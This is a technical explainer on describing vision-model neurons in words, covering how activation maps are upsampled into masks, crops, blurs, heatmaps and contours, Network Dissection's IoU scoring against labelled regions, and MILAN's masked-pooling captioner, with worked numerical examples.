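# Masking, cropping and heatmap highlighting of image regions for describing vision neurons

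## From an activation map to a picture that a captioner can read

A vision model turns an image into numbers over many layers, and interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers in the middle layers represent. One branch of this research describes them in ordinary words. Researchers pick a component of the model, find the images that make it respond most strongly, and have a second model write a short phrase for what those images have in common, such as "dogs' ears" or "striped fabric". They use a second model because a method that splits a model's internals into separate features can yield more than 100,000 of them, and Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, judge it infeasible for people to label that many by hand.

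### Units and their maps

A *unit* is the component under study, such as a channel of a convolutional network, a single neuron in a transformer, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. The model computes the unit's response at many positions in the image, and the grid of those responses is the unit's *activation map*. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each channel's responses already form a grid. A vision transformer cuts the image into square *patches* and turns each patch into a token, a vector that later layers update, so a unit's responses form a list with one entry per token.

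Single neurons make awkward subjects, because some respond to things that have little in common. *Feature Visualization* (2017) has an example from the image classifier GoogLeNet: a neuron that fires for two types of animal face and also for car bodies. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common remedy. An SAE is a small add-on network that takes the model's vector x at one position, expands it into a much longer vector f(x) in which all but a few entries are zero, and rebuilds x from that longer vector:

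f(x) = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training pushes the reconstruction x̂ toward x. Each entry of f(x) is one SAE feature. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features, of which up to 25 could be active at each patch position. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give blue plumage as an example of what a feature might represent in bird classification. Because the SAE runs at every position, each feature has an activation map like any other unit, usually with zeros in most cells.

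The *receptive field* of a unit at one position is the part of the image that can influence its response there. In convolutional networks it is a few pixels across in early layers and widens with depth. In a standard vision transformer, every patch can influence every other from the first layer on. So a bright cell in the activation map shows where the unit responded, but the cause may be elsewhere in the image. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a unit in a scene classifier that fires on patches of grass near animals but not on grass with no animal nearby, so the bright cells would show only grass.

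### Top-activating images and the captioner

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run a large collection of images through the model and rank them by the unit's response. The highest-ranked images are the unit's *top-activating images*. Each image's score is typically the mean of its activation map. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2024) scored 46,684 images by averaging each SAE feature over 576 positions, and kept the five highest-scoring images for each feature. A mean favours images in which the unit fires over a wide area, so a small, strong response can rank below a weak one that covers half the image.

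The *captioner* is the model that turns these images into a description. MILAN, the system in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, uses its own captioner, trained on about 60,000 human annotations of image regions. Recent work mostly prompts a general vision-language model instead. Zhang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter model to describe features inside an 8-billion-parameter one. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra.

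Researchers often check the description with another model, such as OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder map images and text to vectors in one shared space, so the cosine similarity between an image's vector and a sentence's vector measures how well the two match. Researchers compare the top-activating images with the description and take a high average similarity as a sign that the description fits. CLIP can also be the model under study, since its image encoder is itself a vision model, and Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE on it.

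The five unmodified images make poor input for the captioner because each photograph shows many things and the unit responds to only one of them. For example, the top-activating images of a hypothetical unit that fires on dogs' ears would all contain ears, but they would also contain heads, fur, whole dogs and often a lawn. Any of these would account for the set. More photographs help only if they vary what surrounds the ear, and a collection of ordinary dog pictures may never do so.

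Real units behave like this too. For one GoogLeNet unit, *Feature Visualization* shows an image optimised to excite it, which appears to show the top of a dog's head, eyes included. A more varied set of optimised images pointed to fur texture, as did photographs from the dataset, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to excite the unit. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that their captioner, working from top-activating images, described as a bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms. When they added the feature directly to the model's representation of a blank image and asked what was there, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries. They call the captioner's kind of error contextual bias.

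The activation map should help, since it narrows the question from the whole photograph to part of it. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares descriptions of the same top-activating samples with and without heatmaps over the images. Heatmaps typically added about 0.2 to the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well a description separates new activating samples from random ones. That is a large gain, but the results are early, and the heatmaps showed the model's attention rather than the unit's own response. Location is also not always enough to tell what a unit represents. Gu and colleagues show SAE features for birds that fire on nearly identical images and regions but differ in meaning.

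### Back to the pixels

A captioner takes an image as input, so the activation map has to be put back onto the image. For a transformer, the first step is to drop any token that has no position in the image, such as the summary token that many models add, and arrange the rest in a grid, so that 196 tokens become 14 rows of 14. A convolutional channel's activations already form a grid.

The size of the grid limits every later step. Each cell's side is the image's side divided by the grid's side.

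| Map | Image side (pixels) | Grid | Cell side (pixels) | Share of the image per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late convolutional layer | 224 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 2.0% |
| Transformer with 16-pixel patches | 224 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 0.5% |
| DINOv3 encoder, Gu and colleagues | 256 | 16 × 16 | 16 | 0.4% |
| InternVL3 encoder, Ferrando and colleagues | 448 | 16 × 16 | 28 | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 encoder, Ferrando and colleagues | 896 | 64 × 64 | 14 | 0.02% |

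The last column matters more than the one before it. InternVL3 takes a larger input image than DINOv3 does here, but their maps have the same number of cells. Gemma 3's map has 16 times as many.

Suppose the invented dog lies on a lawn in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, and its ear measures 40 by 48 pixels, a little under 4% of the picture. With 16-pixel cells, the smallest block that can hold the ear is three by three cells, or 48 by 48 pixels. With 32-pixel cells, the smallest block is two by two, or 64 by 64 pixels, and the ear fills less than half of it.

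The next step is to stretch the small grid to the size of the image. Copying each cell's value to all its pixels gives a mosaic of squares. The usual method, *bilinear interpolation*, treats each cell's value as belonging to the cell's centre and blends between centres. If a pixel lies among four centres with values a, b (to the right of a), c (below a) and d (below b), and u and v are its horizontal and vertical distances from a as fractions of the spacing, its value is

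(1 − u)(1 − v)a + u(1 − v)b + (1 − u)v c + uv d

If one cell of a 7 by 7 map has the value 8 and the others are zero, the upsampled value is 8 at that cell's centre, 4 at a point 16 pixels to the side, and 0 at 32 pixels. The active cell becomes a smooth hill 64 pixels wide, which looks more precise than the mosaic but contains no more information about where inside the cell the response arose.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) anchored the interpolation at the centre of each unit's receptive field to keep the enlarged map aligned with the image. *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes fixing blocky maps another way, by resizing the grid and then running an averaging filter over it to remove the rectangles' hard edges. Its maps show which parts of an image are relevant to a question, but the grid corresponds to the image in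 the same way.

The enlarged map can then become a heatmap overlay or a mask. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives one algorithm for both. For a heatmap, it converts the map's values to colours, multiplies them by an opacity β and adds the result to the image. For a mask, it replaces values above a threshold with ones and those below it with zeros, then multiplies the image by the result, which turns every pixel below the threshold black.

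Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, studied LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. They arranged neurons' activations at the image tokens in a square grid, enlarged the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, and overlaid it on the image as a heatmap. They then thresholded the same map at its 95th percentile to get a binary mask. In one example image, averaging over the top 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons changed the heatmap and the mask only slightly. The method failed on a second model, InstructBLIP, because that model condenses each image into 32 tokens that do not correspond to squares of the picture, so their activations cannot be arranged in a spatial grid.

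The threshold determines how much of the image the captioner sees. In the example of the single active cell, a cut at half the peak leaves a region 32 pixels wide along its axis, and a cut at a quarter of the peak leaves 48. A 95th percentile taken within one image always keeps about a twentieth of the pixels, or about 2,500 in a 224-pixel picture. That happens to suit the dog's ear, but if the unit responded to a lawn that filled half the photograph, the same rule would show the captioner only about a tenth of it. Other rules avoid this. Bau and colleagues set one threshold per unit over a whole dataset, and Ferrando and colleagues, whose SAE features are exactly zero in most places, could count every patch above zero as active.

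### Five ways to show the region

The picture the captioner receives depends on how the researchers treat the area outside the active region. The invented example of an ear in a 224-pixel photograph can illustrate each treatment. The descriptions below are likely for each picture, but a given captioner may well produce something else.

A *mask* keeps the active region and hides the rest, usually under black. Zhang and colleagues left the most active patches untouched and blacked out the others. For the dog, this leaves a brown shape with stepped edges on a black field. If its outline is clear, the description is "ear". If the mask cuts off the tip, the captioner sees only a patch of brown hair, and "fur texture" or even "brown fabric" becomes likely. The mask keeps the lawn out of the description, but it also hides the rest of the dog, which the captioner sometimes needs to recognise the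 ear. Lanza and colleagues object that this kind of masking removes too much context. They kept the black masks but also gave their captioner the question and answer that accompanied each image in the dataset.

A *crop* is a rectangle cut around the active region and enlarged to the captioner's input size. Enlarging the 48-pixel block around the ear almost five times gives a soft, grainy close-up of hair that a captioner may describe as "fur texture". With a wider rectangle that includes an eye and the muzzle, the description changes to "dog". The crop also removes information about the ear's size and position in the scene. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a model captions image patches one at a time. Its captions for a bird dataset include a close-up of a grassy field, a close-up of a bird's feathers, and a close-up of a blue and white sky with a serene and peaceful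 atmosphere. A captioner describes whatever fills the frame as if it were the whole picture. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) therefore adds crops to the set of whole images and selects the top-activating images from both.

*Blurring or dimming the surroundings* keeps the whole image but makes everything outside the active region less sharp or less bright. The ear stays sharp, while the dog becomes a brown blur and the lawn a green one. A captioner can still recognise the animal, so it would most naturally write "dog's ear", though it could also write "dog". Lanza and colleagues blurred the inactive patches when they scored descriptions with CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN, because black masks had made the scores less reliable in preliminary tests. The fading can also vary with the strength of the response. In the "coldmaps" of *One-Step is Enough*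 (2024), weakly active regions fade and inactive ones are masked in white.

A *heatmap overlay* colours the whole image by the strength of the response. Gu and colleagues used a scale from blue for low to red for high, and their prompt told the captioner that redder regions had higher activation. In the dog picture, everything stays visible, with a red glow on the ear and a blue tint on the lawn. A captioner that follows the colour code writes "ear", but one that mostly ignores it writes "dog on a lawn". The overlay is the only one of the five that normally shows a full range of strengths. However, it obscures the image's own colours, so an ear shown in red might be brown, black or white. This is a serious defect if the unit responds only to brown ears. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses the same display on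 128-pixel images of neurons, enlarging 64 by 64 maps to fit and laying them over the 20 highest-activating images for each concept.

A *contour* is an outline drawn around the active region, which leaves the whole image sharp, with its original colours and textures. Of the five treatments, it gives the captioner the most to describe and directs it least strongly to any one part, so the caption could easily be "dog on a lawn", as well as "ear" or "dog". Like a mask, a contour shows only which parts of the image are inside the region and which are outside, and it depends just as heavily on the threshold. On a 7 by 7 map, the line around the ear would also enclose part of the head and perhaps a strip of grass.

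## Network Dissection: thresholded masks matched to labelled regions

Researchers can use a mask to name a unit without a captioner. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) compares a unit's thresholded activation map with image regions that people have already outlined and labelled. It treats the unit as a detector for one concept and picks the label whose regions best match the map. The output is a label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "striped", and a score for the match. Captioning systems later borrowed the masks, and some recent work still uses the score.

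### The labelled images

Bau and colleagues built Broden, the "broadly and densely labelled" dataset, from five existing datasets. Its labels cover 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, but a texture or scene label covers its whole image. A program gave every pixel one of the eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The average colour appears in 59,250 images, but the average scene appears in only 38.

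### One threshold for the whole dataset

For each unit k, Bau and colleagues ran all the images through the network and pooled the unit's responses from every position of every map. They then chose a threshold T_k that only the top half per cent of those responses exceed:

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

Network Dissection enlarges each activation map to the size of the labels by bilinear interpolation. The mask M_k(x) for image x consists of the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold T_k.

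Suppose the collection has 1,000 images and the unit's map is 7 by 7, which makes 49,000 responses, of which 245 pass the threshold. If the unit responds strongly at one spot per image, those 245 cells lie in 245 different images and the other 755 images get an empty mask. If it responds to lawns, the 245 cells could completely fill five images and leave 995 empty. A per-image rule like that of Pan and colleagues would leave no image empty. With one threshold for the whole dataset, a large mask means the unit responded strongly over much of the image, and an empty one means none of its responses to the image were high compared with its responses across the dataset.

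### Scoring the overlap

The score for unit k and concept c is an intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the area that either covers. L_c(x) is the region of image x that carries label c, and the sums run over images:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The sums include only images with at least one label of the same type as c, because an image that nobody annotated for textures, for example, may still contain them. If the score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for c. A unit that exceeds this threshold for several concepts is labelled with the highest-scoring one.

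This example uses the invented unit that fires on dogs' ears and four images of 224 by 224 pixels, each with labels for some parts and objects. The numbers below are pixel counts.

| Image | Mask | Ear | Mask and ear overlap | Union | Dog | Mask and dog overlap | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 2,500 | 1,920 | 1,500 | 2,920 | 12,000 | 2,400 | 12,100 |
| Close-up of a dog | 5,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
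| Distant dog | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Brown cushion | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | | | 5,500 | 11,120 | | 7,400 | 45,100 |

"Ear" scores 5,500 / 11,120, or 0.49, and "dog" scores 7,400 / 45,100, or 0.16. The unit's label is "ear".

Some later papers give different formulas. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* sums the per-image ratios, which for "ear" would give 0.51 + 0.57 + 0 + 0 = 1.08. A score that can exceed 1 makes no sense with a cut-off of 0.04. Dividing the sum by four gives 0.27, but then the distant dog's 200-pixel ear counts as much as the 6,000-pixel ear in the close-up. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) restates the method using only images that contain the concept. That would exclude the cushion and raise the score for "ear" to 0.54. Firing in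 images without ears would then have no effect on the score, whereas it lowers the score in the original formula.

### Which types of label the units received

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version, breaks down the results by layer for AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, trained on photographs of places. The counts include only units that human raters found interpretable.

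| Type | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable units, of all units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 units in the first layer, and objects account for 114 of the 194 units in the last. No layer has more than 17 units matched to parts.

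To test the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images per unit with the most active patches highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. Raters accepted 37% of Network Dissection's labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. For phrases written by people, the figures were 82% and 91%. The gap was widest for texture units in the last layer, where raters accepted 39% of the automatic labels and 96% of the human ones. Network Dissection labelled one fourth-layer unit "chequered", while people described it as "windows".

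The training task mattered as much as depth. Networks trained to classify places had more distinct detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's object photographs, and ResNet had more than VGG, GoogLeNet or AlexNet. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour input.

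### The 2020 version

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, kept the idea and the 4% cut-off but changed most of the other details. They replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, a network that labels each pixel, and ran it on validation photographs of places that the network under study had not trained on. They set the threshold to keep the top 1% of responses instead of the top 0.5%, and computed it over the enlarged maps instead of the original grid cells. They also wrote IoU as the probability that a random pixel lies in both masks divided by the probability that it lies in either, which is the same pooled ratio as before.

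This version expanded the list of concepts to 1,825, mainly by adding the top, bottom, left and right half of each object as separate parts. The number of parts rose from 234 to 1,452. The new list left out textures and scenes, so no unit could be labelled "striped", even if it responded to stripes.

In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network trained to classify places, the units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 parts. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, the layer with the most matches had 41 units that matched parts and 19 that matched whole objects.

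Using a segmentation model's output as the reference avoids labelling images by hand but introduces the model's errors. Its mean IoU against human labels was 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so a unit that finds chairs perfectly could still get a mediocre score for "chair".

### How the mask and the list steer the name

If Broden had no label for ears, the invented unit would be labelled a "dog" detector with a score of 0.16, four times the cut-off, and nothing in the result would show that a better label was missing. Zhou and colleagues list such cases. Broden has no entry for the corner of a room, and a unit that responds to the legs of wooden stools might get no label because it would overlap so little with whole chairs.

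The relative sizes of the regions matter too. Suppose a mask of area m covers a whole part, of area p, and lies entirely inside an object of area o. Its IoU with the part is p/m and its IoU with the object is m/o. The object wins when m/o > p/m, which is to say when

m > √(p · o)

For an ear of 1,920 pixels on a dog of 12,000, the turning point is 4,800 pixels, a little under a tenth of the picture. On a 7 by 7 map, where each cell covers 1,024 pixels, a mask of five cells is already past it. The unit may respond to nothing except the ear and still come out as "dog", because the enlarged mask has spilled over the rest of the head. (Coarse cells also limit how high the score for a small thing can go at all.)

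Changing the threshold directly changes m. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of responses above the threshold from 0.25% to 4%. Below 0.5% they found fewer objects, and with looser thresholds more units were given general labels such as colours and textures. When the threshold was loose enough, a unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses were both labelled "brown".

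This is partly arithmetic. If the masks cover about 0.5% of all pixels and a colour covers an eighth of them, the IoU for that colour cannot exceed 0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04, even if every masked pixel has that colour. A looser threshold raises this limit. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) argue that size cannot be the whole explanation, because colours and objects cover similar areas on average in their data, yet loosening the threshold favours colours and penalises objects. They conclude that units respond to different concepts at different strengths. When they masked out the activations in one range of strength at a time, the network's prediction changed in 9.7% to 13.8% of cases depending on the range, compared with 12.9% for the top 0.5%. A mask of only the strongest responses therefore leaves out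 activity that the network uses.

### A low cut-off and a score that others can check

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low and objects that nobody explained it. It is low, since a mask and a labelled region of equal area have an IoU of 0.04 when they share less than 8% of that area. La Rosa and colleagues found average best scores of 0.03 to 0.05 in samples of 50 units from each of several networks, so an ordinary unit scores close to the cut-off. Bau and colleagues say that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports comparisons between networks, but it does little to justify the label of any particular unit.

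Network Dissection's rotation experiment is a better defence of the 0.04 cut-off. It replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units, which preserve all the information in the layer, and scored the mixtures against the same labels with the same cut-off. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If 0.04 were so low that almost anything passed, the mixtures should have detected about as many concepts as the original units.

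A unit with a modest IoU can also be a good detector. One VGG-16 unit in the 2020 work had an IoU of only 9.0% for "airplane", but a threshold on its peak response separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average accuracy on the two groups). The unit's mask may fit a plane's outline badly but still appear mostly in images that contain one.

The same work tested whether a unit's label is related to what the unit does in the network. For the class "ski resort", the four most important units had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. With all four switched off, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing a unit that matters for only a few of the 365 kinds of scene should have little effect on overall accuracy. The 2023 critique nonetheless finds removal experiments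 unconvincing because overall accuracy hardly changes.

IoU can still give misleading labels for individual units. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) examined a unit in a ResNet trained on images of places. The unit's high-IoU labels included "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", which don't look much alike. "Ocean" scored exactly 0, although ocean pictures were among the images that activated the unit most.

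Because the score is an explicit formula over a fixed set of images, other researchers can recompute it and test the formula itself. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores by taking the correct concept for each unit, either deleting half of its labels at random or doubling their number with random additions, and checking whether the score fell, as it should. IoU fell for 93.6% of units when labels were deleted and 99.8% when they were added, and was one of five scores to pass both tests. Correlation was better at identifying the right concept for units whose meaning was already known, probably because it does not reduce the responses to on and off.

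These results also count against the common practice of checking a caption only against the images that activate a unit most. By that test, "animal" perfectly describes a unit that responds only to pets. Using CLIP to compare the caption with those images has much the same problem. IoU gives "animal" a lower score because the unit doesn't respond to bears or flamingos.

The list of concepts is easier to change than it was in 2017. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets the user type in any concepts, including combinations such as "(cat and white) or dog", and uses a segmentation model to find them in the images. For the strongest responses of 512 units in a ResNet, the average IoU was 0.079 with the segmentation model's masks and 0.070 with human ones. The method still tests only the concepts that the user thinks to enter.

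### What captioning systems kept

MILAN, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, keeps the thresholding step but replaces the label list with a captioner that applies the mask inside its image encoder. It represents each unit by its 15 top-activating images, masked with one threshold per unit, set at the 99th percentile of that unit's responses. The captioner can produce descriptions such as "splashes of water", for which the older list had no clear equivalent.

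On AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN's descriptions scored 0.38 for similarity to human descriptions, and Network Dissection's labels scored 0.24. The comparison somewhat favours MILAN, which was trained on human phrases of the same kind, while Network Dissection can only return a label from its list. Unlike Network Dissection, MILAN ignores images that contain a concept but do not activate the unit, because its captioner uses only the 15 images that activate the unit most strongly.

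## MILAN: applying the mask inside the captioner's image encoder

Network Dissection only measures how much its masks overlap with labelled regions, but MILAN needs a captioner that can use the masks. Ordinary captioners describe one whole image, while MILAN's has to describe what the masked regions of 15 images have in common. Its developers therefore collected new descriptions to train the captioner and changed how its image encoder handles a mask.

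### What the annotators saw

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, MILAN's developers took about 20,000 units from seven networks: two versions each of AlexNet, ResNet-152 and the image generator BigGAN, and the vision transformer DINO. For each unit, they selected the 15 top-activating images and highlighted the regions where its response exceeded a threshold. They ranked images by peak response rather than mean response, so a strong response in a small area could still put an image in the set.

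Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, described each set. The instructions were to summarise everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence, without mentioning the highlighting. Each description took about 30 seconds.

For one AlexNet unit, the three workers wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three may be right, but the first names parts, the second comes close to describing a texture and the third describes geometry. The workers could not tell from the highlighting which kind of answer to give. Other descriptions, such as "upper portion of animal legs" and "bottom of human faces", place the region within something larger, which a worker could hardly have done from a tight cut-out.

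### Masked pooling

MILAN's image encoder is a ResNet-101 trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which the developers left unchanged. It processes each top-activating image whole and unmasked. MILAN then applies the mask to the channel responses from the first convolutional layer and from each of the four blocks of layers after it.

At each layer ℓ, bilinear interpolation shrinks the mask of image j to the layer's grid. Call the result m_ℓj. MILAN multiplies it into every channel and sums over positions. If g_ℓc(x_j, p) is the response of channel c at position p, the pooled value is

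s_ℓc(j) = Σ_p m_ℓj(p) · g_ℓc(x_j, p)

and the vector for the image joins these values for all channels of all five layers:

v_j = [s_1(j); s_2(j); s_3(j); s_4(j); s_5(j)]

With 64, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, v_j has 3,904 entries.

In a small example, a layer has four positions and two channels, one that responds to fur and one that responds to grass. The ear lies in the top left position and extends into the top right one.

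| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum without mask | Sum with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken mask | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Fur channel | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Grass channel | 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 17 | 2 |

Grass outweighs fur until the mask is applied, after which fur leads by four to one. Suppose a later layer has a single position, where the downsampled mask has the value 0.5 and a dog channel responds with 10. That layer adds 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the image's vector for fur, grass and dog is (8, 2, 5).

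A small recurrent network, the decoder, then writes the description word by word. At each word, it assigns a weight to each of the 15 vectors and uses their weighted combination. The earlier summing discarded all positions, so the decoder gets information that a region is pointed only if some encoder channel responds to points. The final search ranks candidate phrases higher if they fit these regions much better than they fit units in general.

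### Surroundings that survive the mask

MILAN applies the mask after the encoder has processed the whole image. In the first layer this hardly matters, because each position depends on a square only 7 pixels wide, so masking there is almost as strict as cutting out the region. By the last block, every position's receptive field is larger than a 224-pixel image. The dog channel's value of 10 may therefore come partly from the muzzle or even the lawn, and multiplying by the mask cannot remove that contribution.

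The developers wanted some of this, saying that the vectors should give "most (but not exclusive)" attention to the active regions. The unit that fires on grass near animals shows how this could help. A black mask would leave only grass, while the late-layer responses at those grass positions may still reflect the animal nearby. It is unclear whether they contain enough information about the animal for the decoder to mention it.

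A drawback of this method is that MILAN can mistake the context for the highlighted region. The developers list one such failure, a DINO unit that a person described as "the crowd" and MILAN as "Athletes". Leakage of context through the encoder could explain this, since crowds and athletes appear in the same photographs, but so could a decoder that had learned to write "athletes" whenever it found stadium-like features. The paper has no experiment that distinguishes these explanations.

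Blacking out pixels before the encoder runs would stop the leak completely, but it would also outline the region with an edge that isn't in the photograph. Channels that detect edges would respond to that outline, including its steps and corners if the mask comes from a coarse map. The captioner might then describe a unit for clear sky as "blue square". Masked pooling avoids this because the encoder only processes ordinary photographs.

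### Why large regions count for more

The published formula sums over positions and does not divide by the mask's area. In the tiny example, dividing by the mask's total of 1.5 would give 5.3 for fur and 1.3 for grass, the same proportions as before. Within one layer, then, dividing by the area changes only the overall scale of the values.

Images with larger masks count for more when the 15 images are combined. ResNet channel responses are never negative, so their sum grows with the masked region, and a 25,000-pixel lawn gives sums about ten times those of a 2,500-pixel ear with equally strong responses. The decoder starts from the unweighted mean of the 15 vectors. Suppose the ear unit's set contains three close-ups with masks of 5,000 pixels and 12 distant dogs with masks of 500, all with equally strong responses. The close-ups are a fifth of the images but supply 15,000 of the 21,000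 masked pixels, and so about 71% of the mean. The decoder could learn to give long vectors less weight at later steps, but the paper does not compare summing with averaging, so it is unknown how much this corrects the imbalance.

Shrinking the mask causes a second problem for small regions. Plain bilinear interpolation uses only the four mask pixels nearest each cell's centre. On the last block's 7 by 7 grid, those centres are 32 pixels apart, so a region up to 30 pixels wide can fall between them, and the last block then contributes only zeros. The remaining features come from earlier layers, which represent colour and texture better than object identity, so descriptions of tiny regions would probably drift toward words like "red" or "striped". Smoothing the mask before shrinking it would prevent this.

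### The words that came out

The table below gives the paper's breakdown of the human descriptions and MILAN's by part of speech, as percentages of all words. The AlexNet and ResNet-152 rows are for the versions trained on ImageNet.

| Descriptions | Nouns | Adjectives | Prepositions | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, AlexNet layer 1 | 37.5 | 24.3 | 12.2 | 4.8 |
| People, AlexNet layer 5 | 46.0 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.5 |
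| People, ResNet-152 last block | 47.8 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| MILAN, all held-out units | 51.9 | 19.8 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| MILAN trained on classifiers, describing BigGAN | 53.0 | 25.3 | 6.1 | 2.1 |

People used more adjectives to describe neurons in AlexNet's early layers and more nouns for late ones, which agrees with Network Dissection's finding of colours and textures in early layers and objects in late layers. MILAN's descriptions are shorter than the human ones and have about twice the share of adjectives (19.8% against 9.4%). They use about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600 in the human descriptions.

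The last row gives reason for caution about crediting the mask with the extra adjectives, even though a region shown without its object invites words for colour and shape. When people described BigGAN's units, adjectives made up less than 10% of their words in the layers that hold most of the units. For the same network, 25.3% of the words from a captioner trained on classifier units were adjectives. Much of the mix of word types must therefore come from the captioner's training and from the search for distinctive wording.

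When the developers switched off units in a ResNet-18 in order of how many adjectives or prepositions their descriptions contained, accuracy fell faster than when they switched off units at random.

The paper doesn't test MILAN without the mask. It compares MILAN with a version that drops the search for distinctive wording, which lowers the score on AlexNet from 0.38 to 0.34, but both versions use masked pooling. It also varies which networks supply the training descriptions. Setting the mask to 1 everywhere and retraining would show how much of the 0.38 depends on knowing where the unit fired, and how much a captioner could get from the 15 whole photographs.

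### A constant label that beats the captioner

All these scores measure agreement with the human descriptions, and the annotators agreed little with one another. On BERTScore, which compares phrases by matching their word vectors, average agreement between annotators was 0.17 to 0.27 across the seven networks. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 against the same annotators on the four classifiers. It may have scored higher partly because short, general phrases are similar to everyone's descriptions.

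*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* tested that possibility in 2024 by giving every unit the same label, "depictions". The test used 103 ResNet-152 units that the researchers considered reliable because at least two of the three human descriptions had a CLIP similarity above 0.81. The table gives average similarity to the human descriptions on three measures. One of these, mpnet, is a general model for comparing sentences. The BERTScores here are on a different scale from MILAN's. Describe-and-Dissect is the paper's own method, and CLIP-Dissect picks labels from a fixed list of words.

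| Label | CLIP | mpnet | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "depictions" for every unit | 0.7864 | 0.2496 | 0.8541 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.7766 | 0.1089 | 0.8489 |
| MILAN | 0.7698 | 0.1391 | 0.8472 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.7390 | 0.1970 | 0.8368 |
| Annotators with each other | 0.7884 | 0.1215 | 0.8482 |

A single label used for every unit beat all three methods on all three measures. On two of the measures, it also agreed with the annotators better than the annotators agreed with each other, even though the sample was chosen for annotator agreement.

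The researchers were proposing a competing method, and the MILAN they tested was trained on descriptions of networks trained on places, while the ResNet-152 was trained on ImageNet. Neither fact affects the result for "depictions", which they attribute to the annotations. The measures are also partly responsible. CLIP rates almost any two short phrases as similar, so all the scores fall between 0.74 and 0.79, and mpnet ranks the three methods in a different order.

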